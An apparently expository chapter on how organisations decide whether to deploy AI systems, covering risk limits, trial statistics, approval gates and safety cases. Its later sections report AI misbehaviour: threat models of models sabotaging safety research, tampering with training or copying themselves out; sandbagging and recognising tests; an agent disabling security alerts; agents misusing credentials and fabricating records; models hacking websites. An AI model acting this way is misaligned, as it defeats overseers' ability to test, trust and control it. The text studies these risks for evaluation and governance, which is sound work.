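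The baseline should stay the same across decisions. If an organisation compares each new version only with the last one, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this problem among AI developers, some of whom compare their models with human performance, others with their own earlier models or competitors' models.

Srinivasan and Laird also want agencies to write down "no-go criteria" and warning signs before they buy. One warning sign is a vendor that won't answer questions, even to protect trade secrets. They describe how California's Employment Development Department bought an AI system during the COVID-19 pandemic to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The system led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of them legitimate. Officials setting limits in advance would be unlikely to accept half a million wrongful refusals.

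### From a risk tolerance to required safeguards

Engineers cannot test a system against a risk tolerance such as "very few honest people should lose money." *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can turn a tolerance into measurements. The tolerance combines a severity, a probability and a period of time. If severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a harmful event and cap its probability. For example, the cap could be 10% a year for a language model enabling someone to damage critical infrastructure.

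The developer then chooses a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign of danger such as the model's score on a hacking test. It pairs this with a *key control indicator*, a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as how often users succeed in jailbreaking the model. Each pair forms an if-then rule. In an invented example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must have a specified level of protection against theft. This rule is meant to keep the chance of the model causing $500 million of economic damage below 1% a year.

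Once the developer has fixed any two of the three quantities (tolerance, risk indicator and control indicator), the third follows. Suppose the benefits agency decides that at most 40 honest households a year may lose a payment. The risk indicator is the rate at which the agent wrongly flags honest claimants for suspension, and the control indicator is the share of those flags that caseworkers catch before any money stops. With 100,000 claims a year, the agency gets these requirements:

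| Wrongful flags per 1,000 claims | Wrongful flags a year | Share that caseworkers must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 90% |
| 1 | 100 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 40 | None |

If the agent wrongly flagged 4 claimants in 1,000 and a trial showed that caseworkers caught only 70% of the errors, 120 households would lose a payment. The agency would have to improve the review, improve the agent or refuse it. Campos and colleagues apply the same rule to developers, who must pause development until their safeguards reach the required level.

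The arithmetic is harder for an AI laboratory, because nobody can count the cyberattacks that an unreleased model will cause. Campos and colleagues suggest breaking a scenario into steps and asking experts to estimate each one. For example, experts might judge which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. They concede that these links between test scores and harm are still hard to establish, so the final figure may rest heavily on expert guesses.

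Developers mostly don't set a tolerance for harm and instead rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that safeguards are hard to justify unless they are tied to a stated amount of harm. A threshold may require a laboratory to add a filter at a certain test score without specifying how good the filter has to be. Critics can at least dispute an estimate of harm, even if it is uncertain.

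Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this before the final training run. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and commercial pressure grows as a release date approaches. For the benefits agency, the equivalent moment is before it signs the contract. But an organisation knows least about a system at the start, so it should be able to revise a limit later. If it does, it should record why and test the system again on fresh cases. The agency would have a good reason to tolerate more errors if it learned that it could restore wrongly stopped payments within a day, but not if the system had simply missed the old limit.

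### Why the limit should come from outside the developer

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that developers should not set the acceptable failure rate for their own systems. They divide certification into two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate (δ) and the range of conditions in which it must hold (ε). In the second, testers calculate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than δ.

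Levy and Perl's main argument is that δ is a value judgement. Tests can show how often a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, but not how often society should tolerate it. They compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some deaths in return for mobility. If a developer chooses δ while designing the system, the judgement is hidden among engineering decisions, and the people at risk cannot contest it. Developers also have a financial interest in a lenient limit.

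Other dangerous industries already set risk limits in advance. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues report that in British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratic process.

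Levy and Perl acknowledge that no major jurisdiction has set such a figure for AI. Campos and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, developers set their own limits, consult the public and document the result. This approach lacks the independence that Levy and Perl want, but outsiders can at least see and criticise the limit. The benefits agency is better placed because it can set a limit for its vendor. But the agency saves money whenever the agent stops a payment, so a legislature or a panel that includes claimants would be more neutral. Outsiders may also know too little about the technology, and Levy and Perl accept that developers should help define the operating conditions.

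An outside authority can also set a limit that nobody can verify. Levy and Perl illustrate their method with an automatic braking system and borrow aviation's figure of one failure per billion hours. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, to turn a sample of tests into a guaranteed bound. Reducing the margin of error to one in a billion at 99% confidence would take more than two billion billion samples. The example is a proof of concept and does not certify a real vehicle, but a regulator that copied the aviation figure would in effect ban the system, perhaps without meaning to.

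### What a clean test shows

More ordinary limits are achievable. Suppose the vendor rebuilds its agent, and the agency runs it on 3,000 closed claims with known correct answers and finds no wrongful flags. The agent's true error rate may still be above zero, because a system that rarely errs can process 3,000 claims without a mistake by luck.

If the true rate is *p*, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

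*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 3,000 trials this gives about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean run would have been less than 5%. The vendor's earlier agent, which wrongly flagged 4 claimants in 1,000, would have had about a 6 in a million chance of a clean run.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many claims the agent handles. At a small office with 200 claims a month, that limit allows an average of up to one wrongful flag every five months. At a national ministry using the same agent, with the same test record, on two million claims a month, it allows up to about 2,000 a month. Expanding the agent's use therefore requires a separate decision, even if the software hasn't changed.

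The gap between tests and use is far wider for popular chatbots. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in any test may therefore occur many times a day after deployment.

Stricter limits take many more trials to demonstrate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agency would need 29,956 trials without a failure, and there could still be up to 200 wrongful flags a month at the ministry. The agency itself handles 100,000 claims a year, so after the 3,000 clean trials it could still have up to 100 wrongful flags a year. Its caseworkers would then have to catch 60% of them to keep within the limit of 40 households. After about 7,500 clean trials, the agency could meet this limit without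 the caseworkers' check.

### Shared errors, changed conditions and repeated attempts

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. But the agent's errors might come from the way employers format their payroll records, so that it gets the claims of an employer's staff either all right or all wrong. If so, and the 3,000 claims came from only 30 employers, the agency has run only 30 independent trials, and the bound changes from 0.1% of claims to 9.5% of employers.

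Shared errors can also concentrate harm in a short period. An average of 2,000 wrongful flags a month at the ministry might mean 2,000 every month, or none for eleven months and then 24,000 at once when a faulty update reaches every office. An appeals office that copes with 2,000 cases a month could not handle 24,000 at once. Srivastava therefore wants organisations to examine at least one severe but plausible scenario as well as the average loss.

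Safeguards can also fail together. In one of Srivastava's examples, one control fails 10% of the time and another 20%. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is the product of the two rates, or 2%. Without evidence of independence, it could be as high as 10%. At the agency, an automatic filter and a caseworker might both miss an error because they use the same outdated address file.

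The trials must also resemble the cases the system will handle. Levy and Perl state that a certified failure rate is no longer valid once conditions differ materially from those tested. If the law on self-employed income changes in April, closed claims from the previous year are a poor guide to claims in May. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* how testers can correct for a known difference. If self-employed people make up 5% of the test cases but 20% of real claims, each of their cases counts four times, but this correction fails if nobody knows how the two groups differ.

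The calculation also fails if the vendor can keep retesting the same agent until it passes. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error, but a better than even chance of doing so at least once in 14 such tests. The agency should therefore decide in advance how many attempts count, or use a method designed for repeated checking. Li and colleagues provide one, with a bound that remains valid however often testers look at the results and whenever they stop.

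Their bound covers a different danger, that the next task will bring out a type of failure nobody has seen before. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI agents writing software and sorted the sessions into 538 types of failure. On average, testers needed 3,045 sessions before they could put the chance of a new type of failure below 10%. These coding agents failed often, unlike the rebuilt benefits agent, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a clean record on wrongful flags is not evidence about failures the agency never thought to look for, such as the agent sending one claimant's medical letter to another.

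### Gates and weighted scores

Once an organisation has several conditions, it needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the agency rates each proposed system from 0 to 1 on accuracy, cost and route of appeal, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and approves any system that scores at least 0.70. A vendor offers an accurate, cheap system with no route of appeal. Its ratings are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, so it scores 0.45 + 0.27 + 0 = 0.72 and passes. If the agency instead makes a route of appeal mandatory, it rejects the system whatever its other ratings.

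*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) sets out this difference formally. Lavi's "Right-to-Act" rule allows an AI system's decision to take effect only if it meets every condition on a list of yes-or-no conditions. A weighted score instead allows a decision if the weighted sum of its ratings reaches a threshold. Lavi proves that the two rules differ by constructing a decision that fails one required condition but has other ratings high enough to bring the total to the threshold. The weighted score allows this decision, while the Right-to-Act rule blocks it.

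In Lavi's example, an online platform's AI proposes to disable a user's account. The account has repeated automated flags, resembles known abusers and has a suspicious history, and the model is highly confident, so a system that relied on a score would disable it. But nobody has checked whether someone hijacked the user's device or other users coordinated false reports. Under Lavi's rule, the system would send the case to a person or ask for more information. The rule applies to single decisions, but an organisation can use the same logic to decide whether to approve a whole deployment.

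Lavi also claims that no choice of weights can guarantee a required condition unless the score becomes a hard constraint. This is misleading, because the proof works only if the other ratings can reach the threshold by themselves. In the agency's score, accuracy and cost can contribute at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so no system without an appeal can pass a threshold above 0.8. The agency could also keep the threshold at 0.70 and raise the weight on appeals to 0.4, which leaves at most 0.6 for everything else. Either score is still an ordinary weighted sum, though Lavi could reply that it has become a hard constraint.

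Scores are nevertheless a clumsy way to enforce a minimum. With a threshold of 0.81, a system with perfect ratings for accuracy and cost would pass even if its appeal route rated 0.05, which might mean a complaints form that nobody reads. To guarantee an appeal rating of at least 0.5, the agency would have to raise the threshold to 0.9. It would then reject a system with a perfect appeal route and ratings of 0.85 for accuracy and cost, which scores 0.88. A gate lets the agency require a decent appeal route without demanding near-perfect ratings on everything else, and anyone can understand the requirement without calculating it.

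Saparning's proposed AI Deployment Authorisation Score is, despite its name, a set of gates by default. It rates a deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions:

- risk of harm;
- alignment with human goals and professional rules;
- effects on third parties;
- human control;
- auditability, meaning whether its records allow a later investigation.

A deployment must reach the threshold on all five. Where safety is critical, the lower end of each rating's margin of error must also reach the threshold. Saparning permits a weighted total only for low-risk administrative uses.

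This scheme still has two weaknesses. The dimension for third parties combines discrimination with job losses and wider social effects, so good results on one could offset bad results on another before the gate applies. The label "low-risk administrative" also determines whether the gates apply at all. Officials at the benefits agency might easily call the suspension of payments administrative, and a weighted total could then again make up for the lack of an appeal.

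### What gates cost

If a gate's condition is vague, assessors can disagree about whether it has been met. For example, if the agency requires "meaningful human oversight", one assessor may accept a caseworker who approves 300 suspensions a day, while another rejects it. The agency could instead require that claimants see the evidence against them and get a decision within ten working days from someone with the power to overrule the agent. Assessors can check that, but an office could still comply by rejecting every appeal on the ninth day. Lavi leaves open which conditions to choose, and choosing them is the hardest part of using the rule. Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor.

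Each added gate is another chance to reject a good system by mistake. If each gate wrongly fails a good system 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 40% of good systems will fail at least one of ten gates, and about 64% will fail at least one of twenty. People who want to be safe may keep adding gates without noticing how much benefit they are giving up.

A single strict test can have the same effect. If the agency requires 3,000 trials with no wrongful flags, an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will fail about 26% of the time, although it is ten times better than the limit of 1 in 1,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the cautious bounds in their own method may likewise lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. If the agency instead runs 4,750 trials and permits one wrongful flag, it can still show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it will reject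 the same agent only about 8% of the time. It has to choose this plan before testing begins, because deciding to allow a failure after seeing one would loosen the limit.

The agency can reduce these drawbacks by using gates only for the few conditions that nothing else can make up for, such as a legal basis, a working appeals process and a maximum rate of wrongly stopped payments. Several options may pass, including the ranking model and the rebuilt agent. A weighted score is useful for choosing between them because they all meet the minimum on appeals and errors, and the agency can openly debate how much accuracy is worth in money.

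## The burden of proof and the evidence

Even when a limit is set in advance, tests may not show whether a system meets it. Suppose the benefits agency wants to drop the caseworkers' check. The rebuilt agent must then wrongly flag no more than 40 of the agency's 100,000 claims a year, or 0.04%. After 3,000 trials with no wrong flags, its true error rate could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.1%. Since the vendor can't show that the agent meets the limit and a claimants' group can't show that it doesn't, the decision depends on which of them has to prove their case.

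### Two defaults

Under a permissive default, an organisation may deploy a system unless someone shows that it is dangerous, while under a restrictive default it may not deploy the system until someone shows that the risk is acceptable. The same 3,000 trials lead to approval under the first default and refusal under the second.

Most software reaches the public under the permissive default, for good reasons. Most new programs do little harm, so requiring proof for each one would mainly hold back harmless products. Some problems appear only in real use, so no developer could prove beforehand that a program is free of them. An understaffed reviewer can also delay a good system for years without finding anything wrong with it.

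The main argument for the restrictive default is that the developer is best placed to find out how risky the system is. It has the model, the training records and the money for tests, while the people at risk usually have none of these. If critics must prove danger, a developer can benefit from running few tests, because critics then have little evidence to use. Requiring the developer to prove that the risk is acceptable means it has to pay for the tests or give up the sale. Withdrawing a system is also harder than withholding it, because users come to depend on it.

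An organisation can use different defaults for different uses. Hansson's presumption against putting people at risk is a restrictive default, and so is Wang and colleagues' presumption against predictive decisions about individuals. The agency might let staff try a program that summarises meetings until someone finds a problem, but require proof before letting an AI agent suspend payments.

### How likely a bad outcome may be

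The amount of proof an organisation needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a deployment brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it does not, and the probability of the bad outcome is *p*. Refusing brings neither. The expected value of deploying is:

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

Deploying is better than refusing if this is above zero, which means that (1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*. Adding *pB* to both sides gives *B* > *p*(*B* + *L*), so the organisation should approve when:

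*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

Only the ratio of loss to benefit matters:

| Loss compared with benefit | Approve if the chance of the bad outcome is below |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |
| 9,999 times as large | 0.01% |

Being 95% sure that a system will cause no trouble is more than enough for meeting summaries, but far too little when the loss would be 99 times the benefit.

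The agency's original agent had a net gain of £760,000 in a normal year. Suppose a faulty update could make it wrongly suspend 20,000 households at £600 each, for a net loss of £12 million. The limit is then 0.76 / 12.76, or about 6%. But *B* and *L* should be measured against the best alternative. Suppose a simple rule for flagging claims would gain £600,000 a year without this danger. Compared with that rule, the agent's benefit is £160,000 and its loss is £12.6 million, so the limit falls to about 1.3%.

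The rule has the same weakness as any cost-benefit analysis, since it lets the agency's savings offset the losses of 20,000 households. A cap on wrongly stopped payments would rule the agent out even if the chance of a faulty update were tiny. The rule is also useless if someone treats a loss as infinite, as people sometimes do with human extinction. The limit is then zero, so the rule forbids anything with any chance of contributing to extinction, which might include refusing a system.

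### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

An organisation can often wait and learn more before it decides. Suppose waiting costs it an amount *c* of the benefit but reveals whether the system is dangerous. It will then deploy only a safe system, so waiting is worth (1 − *p*)(*B* − *c*). Comparing this with the value of deploying at once shows that waiting is better when:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

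This is the earlier formula with the benefit lost by waiting in place of the whole benefit. If the loss is 99 times the benefit and waiting would forfeit a tenth of the benefit, the organisation should deploy at once only when the probability of the bad outcome is below about 0.1%, instead of 1%.

The calculation assumes that the harm is irreversible. A developer can't recall copies of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once it has published them, but it can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. If switching it off at the first sign of trouble would avoid nine tenths of the loss, the loss falls from 99 to 9.9 times the benefit, and the limit in the basic rule rises from 1% to about 9%. The developer could then learn from deployment while keeping the possible loss tolerable. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued more generally in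 *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold off an irreversible step, even for someone with no particular aversion to risk.

Waiting is worth less if the extra tests are poor. Suppose they catch only half of dangerous systems but never reject a safe one. With the same stakes, the organisation should deploy at once if the probability that the system is dangerous is below about 0.2%, test first if it is between 0.2% and 1.8%, and refuse if it is higher. If no test result could change the decision, waiting only wastes time.

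Delay can do irreversible harm too. If people die while a medical system waits for approval, their deaths belong in *c*, and waiting may no longer be justified.

### What drug approval gets right and wrong

The United States has tried versions of both defaults in its drug law. From 1938, a company had to send evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide went on sale in many other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug, and to prove that it was effective as well as safe.

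A drug's safety and effectiveness must be proved separately. A harmless pill that does nothing fails because patients might take it instead of a treatment that works. A drug that shrinks tumours also fails if it is too toxic. The FDA still weighs safety and effectiveness against each other, and will accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill. An AI developer that can show only that its model performs well has supplied the equivalent of proof of effectiveness, but not of safety.

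The FDA can do great harm by approving a bad drug. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. In 2005, Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Delay also leads to deaths, although they are harder to measure. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, studied a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. On these figures, the benefits of faster review clearly outweighed the harm, and the FDA still required proof. Much of the harm blamed on a restrictive default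 may therefore come from having too few reviewers.

AI is harder to test than a drug. A drug stays the same after approval, but developers replace their models every few months, so a trial lasting several years would mostly test obsolete models. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do, and a general-purpose model has no single use for which to prove effectiveness. But a dangerous model can harm people who never used it, whereas a bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it. This strengthens the case for requiring proof before deployment.

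### American bills on approval before release

The MONITOR Act is the US bill that most resembles drug approval. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a licensing regime in which advanced models would need approval before release. They add that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

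Its main rivals put less of the burden on developers or apply it differently. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains the July version, which required developers to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time they deployed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) covers a fourth bill, which deals with systems already in use.

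| Bill | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, with testing by independent organisations | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal safety standards, and government tests before internal or external deployment; the Commerce Secretary could block a release | Discussion draft in the House |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification and a government power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised by one of its two original sponsors |
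| AI Kill Switch Act | No prior approval; the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee since July |

MONITOR most clearly puts the burden of proof on the developer, who cannot release a model without approval. But the SAFE AI Act's tests would also cover models that a laboratory uses only internally. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the bills, and object mainly that most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

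None of these bills is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring also expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Some in the industry want more regulation. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

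A deadline can turn a restrictive default into a permissive one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI ran out of time. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. American drug law had a similar weakness before 1962, and only Kelsey's persistence kept thalidomide from being approved by default.

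### How to build a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It fits a restrictive default because the organisation that wants approval has to write it. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died.

The writer starts with the claim that the reviewer needs to believe, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. The benefits agency might claim that no more than 40 honest households a year will lose a payment if caseworkers check the rebuilt agent's flags. It could support this with three smaller claims:

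1. The agent wrongly flags at most 100 claims a year. The evidence is the 3,000 clean trials.
2. Caseworkers catch at least 60% of wrongful flags. The evidence is an exercise in which managers planted known errors among the caseworkers' files.
3. Next year's claims will resemble the tested ones. The evidence is a comparison of claimants' circumstances and a check that the law is not about to change.

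If all three are true, the main claim is too. A reviewer then looks for ways the argument could fail. Caseworkers who expected planted errors may have been unusually alert. They might stop looking once real errors become rare. If they catch only 40%, up to 60 households will lose a payment. The agency would have to find better evidence, improve the check or ask to use the agent on fewer claims.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) identifies four kinds of argument a developer can make that an advanced AI model is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it would not try to cause one, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it becomes unavailable as models grow more capable.

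The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and this can ruin the safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case should have identified the danger, but that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

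### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case for the company's models as a group, including Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. Its most detailed argument concerns *misalignment*, which in this report roughly means behavior, other than honest mistakes, that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or that goes against Anthropic's written principles for the model.

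Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, it might sabotage safety research, hide weaknesses in code, tamper with the training of later models, or copy itself out of the company's computers. The company then divides misalignment into three groups:

- misalignment it already knows about;
- unknown misalignment that is *pervasive*, meaning that it affects the model in a broad range of situations;
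- unknown misalignment that is *context-dependent*, meaning that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

For each group, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum across all groups.

This calculation uses eight graded claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reviews them one at a time in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The last column lists his main reservations.

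| Anthropic's claim | Reservation |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are *unlikely* to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning harm without revealing it in their written reasoning | The evidence comes largely from tests, which a covert model might recognise |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is *low* | This is reasonable only if smaller harms are left out |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is *very unlikely* | Tests are least reliable if the model really is misaligned |
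| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is *low* | The support is mostly past experience |
| 5. Safeguards are *likely* to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Anthropic has failed to notice serious incidents before |
| 6. Safeguards are *somewhat likely* to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Anything that escaped detection has probably escaped the safeguards too |
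| 7. The list of threats is *sufficient* | Dealing with eight foreseen dangers says little about unforeseen ones |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately is *low* | The overall risk cannot then be lower than "low" |

Anthropic concludes that the claims imply a "very low" risk, but rates it "low" to allow for uncertainty. Its February report had rated the risk "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

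The company also lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger. Models might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

Mowshowitz agrees with the overall rating of "low" and praises Anthropic for disclosing so much. He objects more to the steps of the argument than to its conclusion. On the fifth claim, he points out that Anthropic ran one test 141,006 times with unintended access to the internet, and that models hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found out only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

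### Whether "unlikely" is good enough

Verbal grades are hard to compare with a numerical limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns numbers to its terms and uses "very unlikely" for any probability below 10%. Anthropic's terms may not follow that scale, but if they did, "very unlikely" would be enough to justify deployment only if the possible loss were no more than nine times the benefit. For a catastrophe that could kill millions, the acceptable probability would be far smaller.

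The risk of several things going wrong together can be much higher if one of them makes the others more likely. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, each with a probability of 10%. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But if one of them is that the model has strong covert capabilities, and this would make each of the others 80% likely, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4%, which is 64 times as high. Anthropic's claims are related in this way, since the company accepts that many of the others would fail if its first claim were false.

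The third claim depends heavily on whether its lines of evidence are independent. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four of them: earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It says two of these make pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and two make it only "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any single line of evidence supports, which can be legitimate. If a model starts with a 10% chance of being misaligned and passes two independent checks, each of which misses a misaligned model 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.4%. If both checks miss the same models because those models recognise tests, it falls only to about 2.2%. If the organisation's limit is 1%, it should approve the model in the first case and refuse it in the second.

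An argument can also fail because one of its facts is wrong. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report came out during that period, and careful reasoning about how well the filters worked would not have revealed that they were off. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and revised its earlier assessment, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026).

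Outsiders have found similar weaknesses in the reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report did not adequately support its rating for the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's staff had less material in August, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report.

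If eight independent claims are each 90% likely to be true, there is only a 43% chance that all eight are, but most ways for one of them to be false would not lead to a catastrophe. For example, a model might have covert abilities but no tendency to use them. Anthropic's argument gives good reason to think that its current models will probably not cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It does not show that the probability is below 1%, let alone 0.01%, because the claims all depend on tests that a misaligned model might defeat.

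Even a precise estimate would not settle whether the risk is acceptable, because that also depends on the benefit and the organisation's risk tolerance. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless. He accepts that good evidence can justify a looser rule, but wants it to be much harder to change the rules, especially when a decision is pending.

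### What tests before deployment can show

OpenAI has been more reserved about safety cases. In guidelines from September 2026, it called them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express. It considers them hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. In aviation, by contrast, a new wing usually behaves much like the previous one.

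A later OpenAI post on measuring alignment explains what each of its methods can show. Nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, so the company combines three kinds of evidence.

Fixed tests check for known problems, such as getting around restrictions, misleading users or exceeding permissions. They show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one on those problems, but not whether it has problems nobody thought to test for. They also can't measure further improvement once models get nearly everything right. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers*, this has already happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate research, so the company is less confident in its rating for that risk.

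Observing models during training and internal use covers a much wider range of real work. This is how OpenAI learned that an agent had disabled security alerts because a user told it not to send Slack messages. But rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors can miss them, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. OpenAI's researchers also use models differently from the public, so a model with no observed failures inside the company may still fail after release.

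In the third method, AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. OpenAI plans to make such searches a core part of the evidence in its safety cases. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but it does not show how often the failure will happen in ordinary use, because the agents look for unusual conditions.

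Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the agency's 3,000 trials and behaves perfectly in those. Only about 300 trials then show how it behaves when it believes its actions are real, and the upper bound on its error rate rises from about 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every trial, a clean record is no evidence of how it will behave in use.

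A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible, whether people instruct a model to do it or the model chooses to. A misaligned model might do it to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. A low score could therefore mean that the model is harmless or that it is hiding what it can do.

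Recognising a test does not always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Test results can therefore help a developer choose the safer of two models, even when they can't show that either is safe enough. More realistic tests would help, and OpenAI now has models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. But when it simulates the responses of a model's software tools, small inconsistencies can still reveal the test, and newer models are better at noticing them.

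## Who decides and who can refuse

Evidence about an AI system is rarely enough to decide whether to deploy or expand it. After reading the same results from 3,000 clean trials, one official may approve the benefits agency's rebuilt agent and another may refuse it. The decision also depends on who makes it, what that person stands to gain, and whether anyone else can stop them.

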